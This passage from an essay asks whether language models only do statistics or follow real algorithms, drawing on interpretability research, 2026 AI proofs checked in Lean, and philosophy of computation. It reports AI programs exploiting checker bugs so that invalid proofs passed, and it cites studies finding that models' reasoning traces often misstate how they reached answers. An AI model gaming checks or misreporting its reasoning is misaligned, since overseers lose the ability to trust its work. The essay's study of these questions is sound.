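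When asked how it got 95, however, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. It probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by having to predict the answers to sums. So a model's ability to state a rule is poor evidence that it follows the rule. But the trace covers only answers the model gives immediately. If a model writes out the columns one by one, it may use the carried digit it has just written, and then the description would be accurate.

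The trace closely resembles rounding to multiples of five and then using the final digits. This method can be exact for numbers up to 99, but unlike column addition, it doesn't extend to longer numbers just by repeating the same steps.

A transformer trained only on addition can learn a more regular method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it used. They then copied its weights into a larger network and trained it mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

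These findings make it hard to distinguish heuristics from algorithms by looking at single neurons. A neuron that is active for certain inputs and favours a certain set of answers counts as a heuristic in Llama, but most neurons in the modular addition network also fit that description. The two networks differ in how their neurons work together. In the modular addition network, one formula with five frequencies explains 95 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the answers are nearly always right. Nikankin and colleagues found several types of heuristic in Llama but no single formula that covers them all. Earlier researchers had found circular features in a language model fine-tuned on addition, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as one part of a more complex mechanism. Whether a collection of local rules amounts to an algorithm therefore seems to be a matter of degree, depending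 on how short a description covers all the rules and how wide a range of inputs they get right.

A model that lacks a textbook procedure for arithmetic can still work in a less shallow way on other tasks. Anthropic found that when Claude writes rhyming verse, it selects the word that will end a line, then writes the line to lead to that word. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore still prepare for tokens that come much later. Researchers have also reported signs of look-ahead in a chess network.

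### Tracing answers back to training documents

Another way to find out whether a model retrieves its answers is to identify which training documents contributed to them. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would take far too much compute, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate from the weights how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training.

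Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of their training text. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended mostly on different documents. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. They often showed how to solve a similar problem, using a formula or code, and the same document tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type.

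If the models had retrieved stored solutions, their answer to a problem about the slope of a line should have depended on documents containing that problem's numbers. The results are evidence against this, although the study sampled only a small part of the training text and may have missed documents containing some of the answers. The results also suggest that one model can rely on stored answers for one kind of question and on something more general for another. But the influential documents don't show what the model learned from them. A page that explains how to find a slope could lead to one general procedure in the weights, or to many heuristics that work for most slopes.

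## AI proofs and the written reasoning behind them

Computing influence functions requires a model's weights and training text, and companies usually don't release either for their strongest models. Outsiders can still check what those models produce. The best evidence from such output comes from mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 solved problems that had been open for decades and so had no published solution to copy.

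### The results of 2026

In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs. For large n, Erdős found grids with about n^(1 + c / log log n) pairs, where c is a fixed positive number. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

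The proof used class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory developed for quite different purposes. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians published a paper the same day that verified the argument and rewrote it in ordinary mathematical language. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the field's most prestigious journal without hesitation if a human had submitted it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Noga Alon wrote that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

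On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked together on the proof. On 6 October, the company released 722 papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to optimisation problems.

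On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to n can stray from a simple estimate. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the proof as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude.

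### What a proof checker establishes

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's roughly century-old definition of a proof as a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A then B". A program can check such a list by comparing each line with the axioms and the lines before it. Lean's rules are more elaborate, but it also checks every step mechanically. The result would be the same if someone had typed the proof at random, so a reader can know that a proof is correct without knowing how a model found it.

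A Lean check covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what people think the model proved. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, saying that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 October theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

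Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe how AI programs exploited flaws in Lean in the summer of 2026, causing it to accept invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Nanoda, an independent checker, also missed the errors.

The Riemann proof has passed stricter tests. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was in Lean's standard library before Alpöge's proof. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a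 Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

A Lean proof doesn't show that a written argument published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. So the theorem could be true even if the written proof contained a mistake.

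### What the results rule out

These proofs refute the claim that a language model can only repeat what it has seen. In the unit-distance case, most of the literature assumed the opposite of what the model proved, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have reached the wrong answer.

A weaker claim is that the models only combine methods that people had already published. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) takes roughly this view of the Navier–Stokes proof, which built on a research programme by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and on work by Alpöge and Buckmaster. The unit-distance result also gives the claim some support. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the unit-distance problem without internet access. It carried forward partial results and failed attempts over 15 rounds, and arrived at the same central idea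 as OpenAI's model. Unless the solution was already in Gemini's training text, this suggests that existing mathematics contained enough clues to lead two different models to the same idea.

The Unique Games proof fits the claim less well. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a recursive construction. She also complained that the paper was almost unreadable and that many of its citations were irrelevant.

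None of this shows how the models found the proofs. Klainerman points out that a program could search all possible proofs in a fixed formal system and would eventually find one if it existed. That would be hopelessly slow, because if a proof had 100 steps with ten options at each, there would be 10^100 sequences to search. A model that finds long proofs must therefore be very good at narrowing the options, but it might do so with a general method or a bag of heuristics.

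A verified proof also gives little information about how often the model fails. Suppose a model gets a proof right only once in 1,000 independent attempts. In 5,000 attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.993

and a checker can pick out the successful attempt.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises how much the Riemann proof depended on things outside the language model. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Claude relied on Lean, a symbolic program, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus is right that this was a hybrid system with an expert in charge, but that doesn't explain all the year's results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of the October results came from a single prompt.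 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated to Quanta Magazine that the unit-distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without Lean.

The kinds of problem that models solve might offer a clue to their methods. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed in August that nearly all the most famous problems models had solved, including the unit-distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, were solved with counterexamples. This would make sense if the models' main advantage were the ability to try many unlikely constructions quickly.

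But Gowers warned that it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. This could be called a counterexample to the claim that beyond any number there is an odd number that is not such a sum. Nobody thinks of the theorem that way, because the difficult part is proving something about every large odd number. The pattern also weakened within months. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that infinitely many zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and its proof isn't a counterexample in any natural sense.

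Some mathematicians now think AI's main gap is in developing theories and concepts. Idrissi uses language models a great deal in research but reports in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) having seen little evidence that they can build a theory over time or decide which results should organise a paper. Klainerman similarly argues that proving theorems doesn't show a capacity to invent new concepts.

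### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is probably the best statistical account still available. Kambhampati doesn't deny that reasoning models work, and told Quanta Magazine after the unit-distance result that "we are in wondrous times". He thinks that such a model has absorbed a vast number of written solutions, and that its intermediate text works like the mumbling people do to jog their memory. The extra words make a useful continuation more probable, even if they don't describe any reasoning. The model then combines pieces that resemble steps in the solutions it absorbed. This would explain why models have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results and reward the good ones.

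The account is only informative if some result would count against it, and that depends on what the model is supposed to retrieve:

| What the model retrieves | What this would forbid | The 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | A correct proof of an open problem | Contradict it |
| Methods, which it adapts to new problems | A proof whose central method has no close precedent | Unit distance fits; Unique Games may not |
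| Single steps | Almost nothing, since every proof consists of familiar kinds of step | Can't test it |

The middle version is the most interesting, but outsiders can't easily test it. They would need to search the training text for precedents and agree beforehand on how close a precedent must be. Mathematicians might disagree about whether a code built recursively from older ideas is new or an adaptation. People also solve problems by adapting methods they have read about, so even if this version is true, the models may still be reasoning.

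If the model retrieves only single steps, most of the work is choosing the right ones and putting them in order, and retrieval doesn't explain how it does that.

Kambhampati's other claim, that models usually don't learn the algorithm for a task, is easier to test. If he is right, they should become unreliable when a problem needs many more steps than their training prepared them for, and he takes the Apple puzzle results as an example of this limit. A single brilliant proof would not be evidence against him, but it would be if a model kept applying a procedure correctly far beyond the number of steps its training prepared it for.

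### Experiments on reasoning traces

Experiments reported by Quanta Magazine suggest that a model's intermediate text often doesn't describe its reasoning, so researchers can't rely on that text to learn how the model found a proof.

In 2025, Kambhampati's group trained models on examples that contained a problem, a reasoning trace and a solution. When the researchers replaced all the correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. They also found that a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still reached the right solution.

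A 2024 experiment at New York University went further and replaced the words with strings of dots, which could work about as well as a readable chain of thought. One explanation is that a transformer processes all positions in parallel, so each extra dot lets it do more computation before it answers. But the dots are all the same, so they can't record an intermediate result, such as the current order of the five cups. The experiment therefore shows that words are sometimes unnecessary, which is compatible with the theorems about what written steps add.

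In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied leading open-source reasoning models on benchmark mathematics questions. They found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in the models' written reasoning had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and that removing half of the steps barely reduced performance. This is good evidence that much of the text was dispensable, but not that all of it was meaningless. The other 40 to 70 per cent of the steps had more than a minimal effect, and even a dispensable step can be a real calculation. If someone adds a column of figures twice to be safe, erasing either calculation leaves the answer unchanged.

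Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and New York University, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models much incentive to write faithful reasoning traces. Training that rewards only the final answer will reward any text that leads to it. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but this did not accurately describe what happened inside the network.

These findings fit Kambhampati's view that traces aren't records of reasoning, but they don't rule out reasoning. A model that gives the right answer after a row of dots must have computed it somewhere, and it might have used a general procedure or many heuristics.

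Bubeck rejects this line of criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that the unit-distance model "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at its chain of thought, which OpenAI had released. The company actually released a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. The summary may describe the ideas in the proof accurately, but readers can't tell from it whether the original text faithfully recorded how the model found them.

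Bubeck has a stronger case when he says that findings about older models may not apply to new ones. The experiments show that a transformer can give correct answers without a meaningful trace, but the percentages apply only to the models and questions in the study. Long proofs may well depend more on their traces than benchmark questions do, since a model can take only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it writes each token. To find out, researchers would have to delete or alter steps in the raw traces of the strongest models, which only the companies can do at present.

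### Proofs that nobody understands

Other critics are more concerned with whether people understand the result than with how the machine works. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A mathematician can in principle check one without trusting anybody, and can reuse its ideas. Millions of lines of Lean code don't offer this, even if every line is correct.

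DeMillo and Lipton say that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now make three objections to leaving that process out.

The first concerns definitions. Under Leonhard Euler's formula, the number of vertices of a solid with flat faces, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they worked out which solids the formula covers, and a checker that accepted a faulty definition would not have helped them. Faulty definitions are a serious worry for a theorem that depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, but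 much less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already examined its formal statement.

DeMillo and Lipton also object that a checker is software, and that it runs on other software that may have faults. The bugs of summer 2026 show that this is a real danger. But human referees make mistakes too, and independently written checkers are unlikely to share every mistake. Nanoda's failure shows that they can share some.

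DeMillo and Lipton's remaining objection is that even a faultless proof is of little use if nobody can learn more from it than that the theorem is true. Idrissi's remarks suggest the reply that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, even if its proof isn't illuminating. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would be interested, but he would regard the work as unfinished until he understood why the answer was true. This seems a better description than DeMillo and Lipton's, since it allows a proof to establish a theorem before anyone can explain why the theorem is true.

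DeMillo and Lipton object to proofs in which every step follows a rule, whereas earlier critics complained that language models didn't follow rules. Their objection would also apply to an unreadable proof found by an ordinary search program, so it has no bearing on whether the language model was only matching patterns. A proof that a machine helped produce can also be made readable later. Mathematicians published a readable account of the unit-distance proof on the day OpenAI announced it. Explaining the Riemann proof will take longer. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, which reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but didn't yet prove any of them outright.

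## Whether the distinction is coherent

People who call a machine merely statistical, or say that it really follows rules, don't all mean the same thing. They have used at least six versions of the contrast:

| What differs | "Merely statistical" | "Really algorithmic" |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers fitted the system to examples | Someone wrote its instructions |
| Information used | Only counts of which items occur together | Something more abstract |
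| Source of answers | Storage | Computation |
| Range | Inputs much like the training examples | Every input of the right kind |
| Variables | Links between particular items | Slots that any item can fill |
| Norms | The system merely tends to give certain answers | The system follows a rule that makes answers right or wrong |

A version of the distinction is useful only if no system can be on both sides and we can find out which side a system is on. Critics tend to assume that people are on the algorithmic side, which isn't always true.

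### Training and surface counts

The version about training is the easiest to check, because developers know how they made a system. But a system can learn from examples and still carry out a general method, as the small network that learned modular addition does. A programmer can also write a lookup table by hand, which uses no general method. Children learn to speak largely from examples and nobody writes their instructions, so on this version they would be statistical too.

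The version about counts does exclude something, since it fits a trigram model but not a large language model. Gilestro lists some of the evidence in *The Mimicry Trap*. Gurnee and Tegmark read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of Llama-2 models, which had never been given this information as a map. Templeton and colleagues split the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into about 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and some for abstract ideas such as deception. When they fixed a feature at a certain value, the model's behaviour changed predictably. Calling such features a more abstract kind of statistics would make every regularity that a system uses count as statistics, and people would be statistical too.

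### Stored answers and Block's machine

The clearest case of a system that stores its answers is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which has a reply to everything a judge might say. Block supposed that a large team of clever people had written the replies, "working for a very long time, with a very large grant", so the team did all the thinking in advance. The example supports what Block called psychologism, the view that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

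Nobody could build the machine, because even if a judge had only 20 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns could go in 20^30, or about 10^39, ways. Gilestro therefore argues that any real system that passes a demanding enough test must do more than look things up. Real language models are also too small to store all their training text. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and its training text roughly 4,000 to 15,000, so the model is about 30 to 100 times smaller. As Gilestro admits, the size difference only rules out storing everything. A model can still memorise particular passages and test questions, and an ordinary file-compression program also makes text smaller without understanding it.

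Millière and Buckner suggest treating Block's machine as the default explanation, to be ruled out first. A student who found the answer key online may get full marks, so we learn little from the marks until we can rule that out. This seems sensible for a particular test result, but it doesn't divide systems into two kinds. People, for example, remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 347 × 892. We can measure the difference between remembering and working out by how much more a system must store to answer a wider range of questions.

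### Range and variables

The range of inputs a system handles correctly is also a matter of degree. Even people lose their place in long multiplications. Researchers can measure this range by testing the system on larger inputs, but the results don't establish how wide it must be for the system to count as "really" adding.

The version about variables seems more promising, because a rule such as "add -ed to any verb stem" applies to stems its user has never heard. Millière and Buckner describe a test called SCAN, in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. A network that has learned "jump" and "walk twice" should be able to carry out "jump twice". Early networks did much worse on new combinations than on those in training. Later transformers did well or perfectly, some with changes to their design or training data. In 2023 Lake and Baroni got good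 results from a standard transformer by training it on a long series of different artificial tasks, and its errors resembled people's.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a harder test, introduced by Premack in 1983. The solver sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether both pairs show the same relation. Two squares match two smiling faces, because the pictures within each pair are the same. A square and a circle match a smile and a frown, because the pictures within each pair are different. Two squares don't match a smile and a frown. One algorithm compares the pictures within each pair, stores the two results, and then compares them. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees can pass the test with the help of symbols, but pigeons have not been shown to pass it.

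Suppose a child passes a test of whether two things are the same when the things are shapes or faces. If the child has a general variable for "same", the child should also pass with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the variable covers only shapes and faces. So whether a system has a variable depends partly on the range of values the variable can take. No physical system has a variable that can take any value. People can't tell apart two patterns that differ only in ultraviolet light. GPT-3 receives "940" as one token but "941" as "9" and "41", which makes it harder for the model to treat all numbers alike.

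### Plus and quus

Even if a system has a variable with a wide range, it may be unclear which rule the system applies to it. Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which develops an argument he found in Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus":

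x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions. If the person meant quus, the answer that agrees with past use is 5.

The person could say that they had a procedure in mind, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. The person could also say that they were disposed to answer 125 all along. But dispositions are finite, since nobody can answer a question about numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and they include mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry has dispositions that fit a function other than addition, but we say that this person adds badly. A rule determines what people ought to answer, which may not be what they will answer. An observer may prefer addition because it is simpler than quus, but Kripke objected that the sceptic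 is asking what fact would make either hypothesis true.

Kripke also applied the problem to machines. A column adder has no part that checks whether a number has reached 57, as computing quus would require, but its carrying mechanism can still jam on large numbers. We can then say either that the machine adds and has a fault, or that it computes some other function perfectly. For a cash register, the makers' purpose settles which description is right.

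Nobody designed the procedure inside a trained network, but part of the problem can be tested there. Before the modular addition network generalised, it answered its training pairs correctly and most other pairs incorrectly, so it was computing something like quus. Researchers could find this out by testing the other pairs. It is harder to say what would make the wrong answers mistakes by the network's own rule. One candidate is training, which rewards some answers and penalises others. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) uses a similar idea in a different argument. Some philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if a selective process like evolution produced it, and the paper argues that training qualifies. But if all the training sums were below 57, training would favour plus and quus equally.

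Kripke's Wittgenstein concluded that no fact about an individual settles whether they are adding or computing quus. People count as adding when their community accepts their right answers and corrects their wrong ones. A critic can reasonably say that language models take part in such practices only partly or not at all. But if the problem of quus shows that nothing inside a network makes it add, it also shows that nothing inside a person makes them add.

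### Whether a rock runs every program

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a broader doubt about whether running a particular program is a fact about an object at all. Chalmers sets out Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), using a simple machine that switches between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical condition is never the same twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it. We can therefore label its conditions in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does. By grouping the conditions differently, we can make the rock match any other machine that takes no input.

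In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replied that a machine's program also covers what it would do in other circumstances. A cash register that shows 85 for 47 and 38 is adding only if it would have shown 86 for 47 and 39. Putnam's grouping only describes what the rock did during those seven minutes. With slightly different weather, the rock might not have gone from A to B. If the machine also has states C and D that it didn't enter, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

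Chalmers himself showed that this reply was not enough. A rock with a clock attached goes through its states reliably, and a dial with many settings can supply the missing states. Requiring the machine to respond to input helps, but still allows odd results. Imagine a program that checks whether each number it receives is prime, but always outputs 0. If we add a dial and an input recorder to a much simpler device that also always outputs 0, that device counts as running the prime-checking program, although it never checks anything.

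Chalmers therefore required the parts of the program to correspond to separate parts of the object, which must affect one another as the program specifies. A column adder, for example, keeps the digits and the carry in different places. If someone changes only the carry, from 0 to 1, the next digit must go up by one. A rock, like nearly all objects, doesn't have parts that behave this way.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defended the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every ordinary object goes through the same sequence of states as a program does during one particular run. Chalmers had already accepted something close to this. The claim hardly matters for addition, since we call something an adder because of what it would do with numbers other than the ones in that run.

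Searle thought a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but that a deeper problem would remain. He argued that something is a symbol only in relation to someone who treats it as one. But that applies equally to a pocket calculator, so it doesn't support the claim that calculators run algorithms and language models don't. A claim can also depend on a choice of description and still be informative, just as a train's speed is useful to know even though it depends on a frame of reference.

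### Several algorithms in one network

Shagrir has emphasised that Chalmers's conditions still allow a single system to run several programs at once. This has become a practical problem for interpretability researchers. They propose an algorithm, look for parts of a network that correspond to its variables, change those parts, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. If it does for every such change, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. But the result depends on how they translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables.

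In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. Exclusive-or can be built from simpler operations in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The network was small enough to search all its sub-networks, and 85 of them computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical operations. When the researchers started from two particular algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In further experiments, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

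The totals overstate the problem, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, which gives the candidate explanations few chances to disagree. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer explanations. But the problem can persist in larger networks. In one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that performed the task.

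*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result. Under fairly mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm for the task if the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The assumptions include that the network solves the task and that no layer loses information about the input.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond their theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a model is given text about Juana and Kristi finding a mango, followed by "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The researchers trained a second network to act as the translation. When this network was powerful enough, even language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the task perfectly. The translation was performing the computation itself, much as an overly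 complicated probe can compute the quantity it is supposed to find.

A simpler translation leaves less room for this. Sutter and colleagues also tried linear translations, which only compute weighted sums of activations, and only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. As training progressed, simpler translations became sufficient. This suggests that the simplicity of the translation needed to reveal a procedure partly measures how far that procedure belongs to the network. But networks may store some information in forms that a linear translation misses, and nobody has found a principled limit on how complex a translation may be.

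Geiger and colleagues see this theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. They accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all these algorithms, but they think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a translation fitted to some inputs will work for others. In a network that had learned Premack's test, researchers used only a linear translation to find the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Huang and colleagues found that linear translations helped predict how well a model would handle new versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two amounts when the price is in Turkish lira.

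Geiger and colleagues also discuss a case much like quus, in which a simple algorithm fits a network on every input but one. A more complicated algorithm with the exception built in fits perfectly. The simple one may still explain more, for example if the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. But the usual test for causal abstraction handles such partial explanations badly because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, an algorithm either passes or fails.

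### Humbler descriptions

Denying that a system has an algorithm takes as much care as finding one. Critics skip that work when they conclude that a system lacks some ability just because it can be described in humble terms, such as "next-token prediction". Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. Minsky and Papert did the work for perceptrons by proving that certain kinds of weighted votes can't determine whether a figure is connected.

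In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Bertram Højer gives another example of a successful humble description. Some networks learn a list of numbers for each word, and researchers proved that these lists approximate a compressed table of how strongly words are associated. Højer asks whether a language model's extra complexity should change how we describe what it computes. It probably should, because a language model has many layers that process words in context, and nobody has proved that the whole model amounts to such a table.

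### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, describes a related mistake called the mimicry trap. Someone decides in advance that a certain kind of being lacks an ability, then reclassifies as imitation anything it does that would normally be evidence of that ability. Gilestro's oldest example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston. Before her poems came out in 1773, eighteen prominent men questioned her and attested that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson still insisted that in her case religion "could not produce a poet," and apparently no poem could have changed his mind. Gilestro stresses that the comparison with AI concerns only the form of the argument.

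Gilestro tests whether sceptics about language models are in the trap by asking them to imagine that the models keep improving and to say at what point they would stop calling what the models do mimicry. Their answer must describe something measurable that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal, and they must give it before the results come in.

Gilestro supports this with an argument from probability. Suppose a sceptic puts the odds that a model has "real" understanding at 1 to 9, and regards such understanding as separate from both the model's behaviour and its inner workings. Every observation is then equally likely whether or not the model has it, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 whatever researchers find.

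The demand is fair to people who make predictions, but less fair to people who offer definitions. If we define a forgery as a painting falsely presented as a certain artist's work, we don't have to say how good it must be before it stops being a forgery. Luciano Floridi defines intelligence as something that requires processing meanings, says language models process only form, and concludes that they aren't intelligent. Gilestro objects that no observation could count against this unless Floridi says what would show that a model processes meanings. But Gilestro defines intelligence as flexible success in many environments, which makes the opposite conclusion easier to reach. We can't tell from either definition which procedures a model runs.

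The sceptics' better reply is that a system's history affects what its performance shows. Imitating written solutions can't explain how a crow bends a wire into a hook to reach food, but it is a serious rival explanation of a language model's success, because the model has learned from text by people who had already solved a great many problems. Sceptics who discount the model's success for this reason aren't showing prejudice against it.

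Gilestro accepts that a system's history is evidence, but questions how much it should count once we know more about the system. If the same language model had arrived on an alien probe, with nothing known about its training, many people would probably credit it with more intelligence. That might be reasonable at first, since they would have less reason to suspect imitation. But as researchers learned how the model worked inside, its origin should matter less.

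The reply from history also meets Gilestro's conditions, because it implies that the sceptic would change their mind if a model solved problems with no close precedent in the training text and had a general procedure in its weights. The sceptic would have to say beforehand how close a precedent must be to count. Someone who thinks models don't answer to norms can also propose a test, such as whether a model finds and corrects its own mistakes in an unfamiliar kind of task without a hint that there are any.

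Gilestro also asks what failures would make believers credit the systems with less. Early language models often said that "strawberry" contains two r's, which Gilestro attributes to their receiving tokens instead of letters. This is plausible, but if it is right, the models should do better when someone separates the letters. If they didn't, and a believer blamed first the wording of the question and then the size of the model, the belief would be as unfalsifiable as Jefferson's. Someone who thinks that a network adds column by column could predict that it will stay accurate on numbers twice as long as those in training, and that changing the carry inside it will change the next digit by one. If the predictions fail, the believer should give up the claim or limit it to a smaller range.

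### The versions that survive

The version about training fails because the same system can fit both descriptions. The version about counts is clear, but it is false of current language models. The version about norms may matter for questions about meaning or responsibility, but neither a list of answers nor a diagram of the mechanism can settle whether a person or a machine meets it. It therefore gives no reason to think that people have some inner rule-following that machines lack.

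The differences in storage, range and variables are real, but they are matters of degree, and one model can differ from task to task. These differences matter even without a sharp boundary. A company that wants a model to do its accounts needs to know how large the numbers can get before the model starts making mistakes. The claim that a model "really adds" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which numbers it covers and how reliable the answers are. If the claim is about the model's inner procedure, it also matters how simple the translation from the weights to that procedure can be.

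## Risk arguments that begin from "only statistics"

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not (text in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The letter's organisers cited the stochastic parrots paper to support their claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" posed serious risks. That paper denied that language models understand anything, and its authors objected within days.

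People have drawn at least three conclusions about danger from the premise that a language model is only statistics: that talk of catastrophe is a distraction, that the models are unsafe to rely on, and that their good behaviour may not last. Each needs another premise, which is usually the weakest part of the argument.

### Present harm and imagined catastrophe

On one version of the argument, a language model only recombines word forms, so it has no aims and can't try to take control of anything. Warnings about a takeover therefore distract from the harm that companies and users are doing now.

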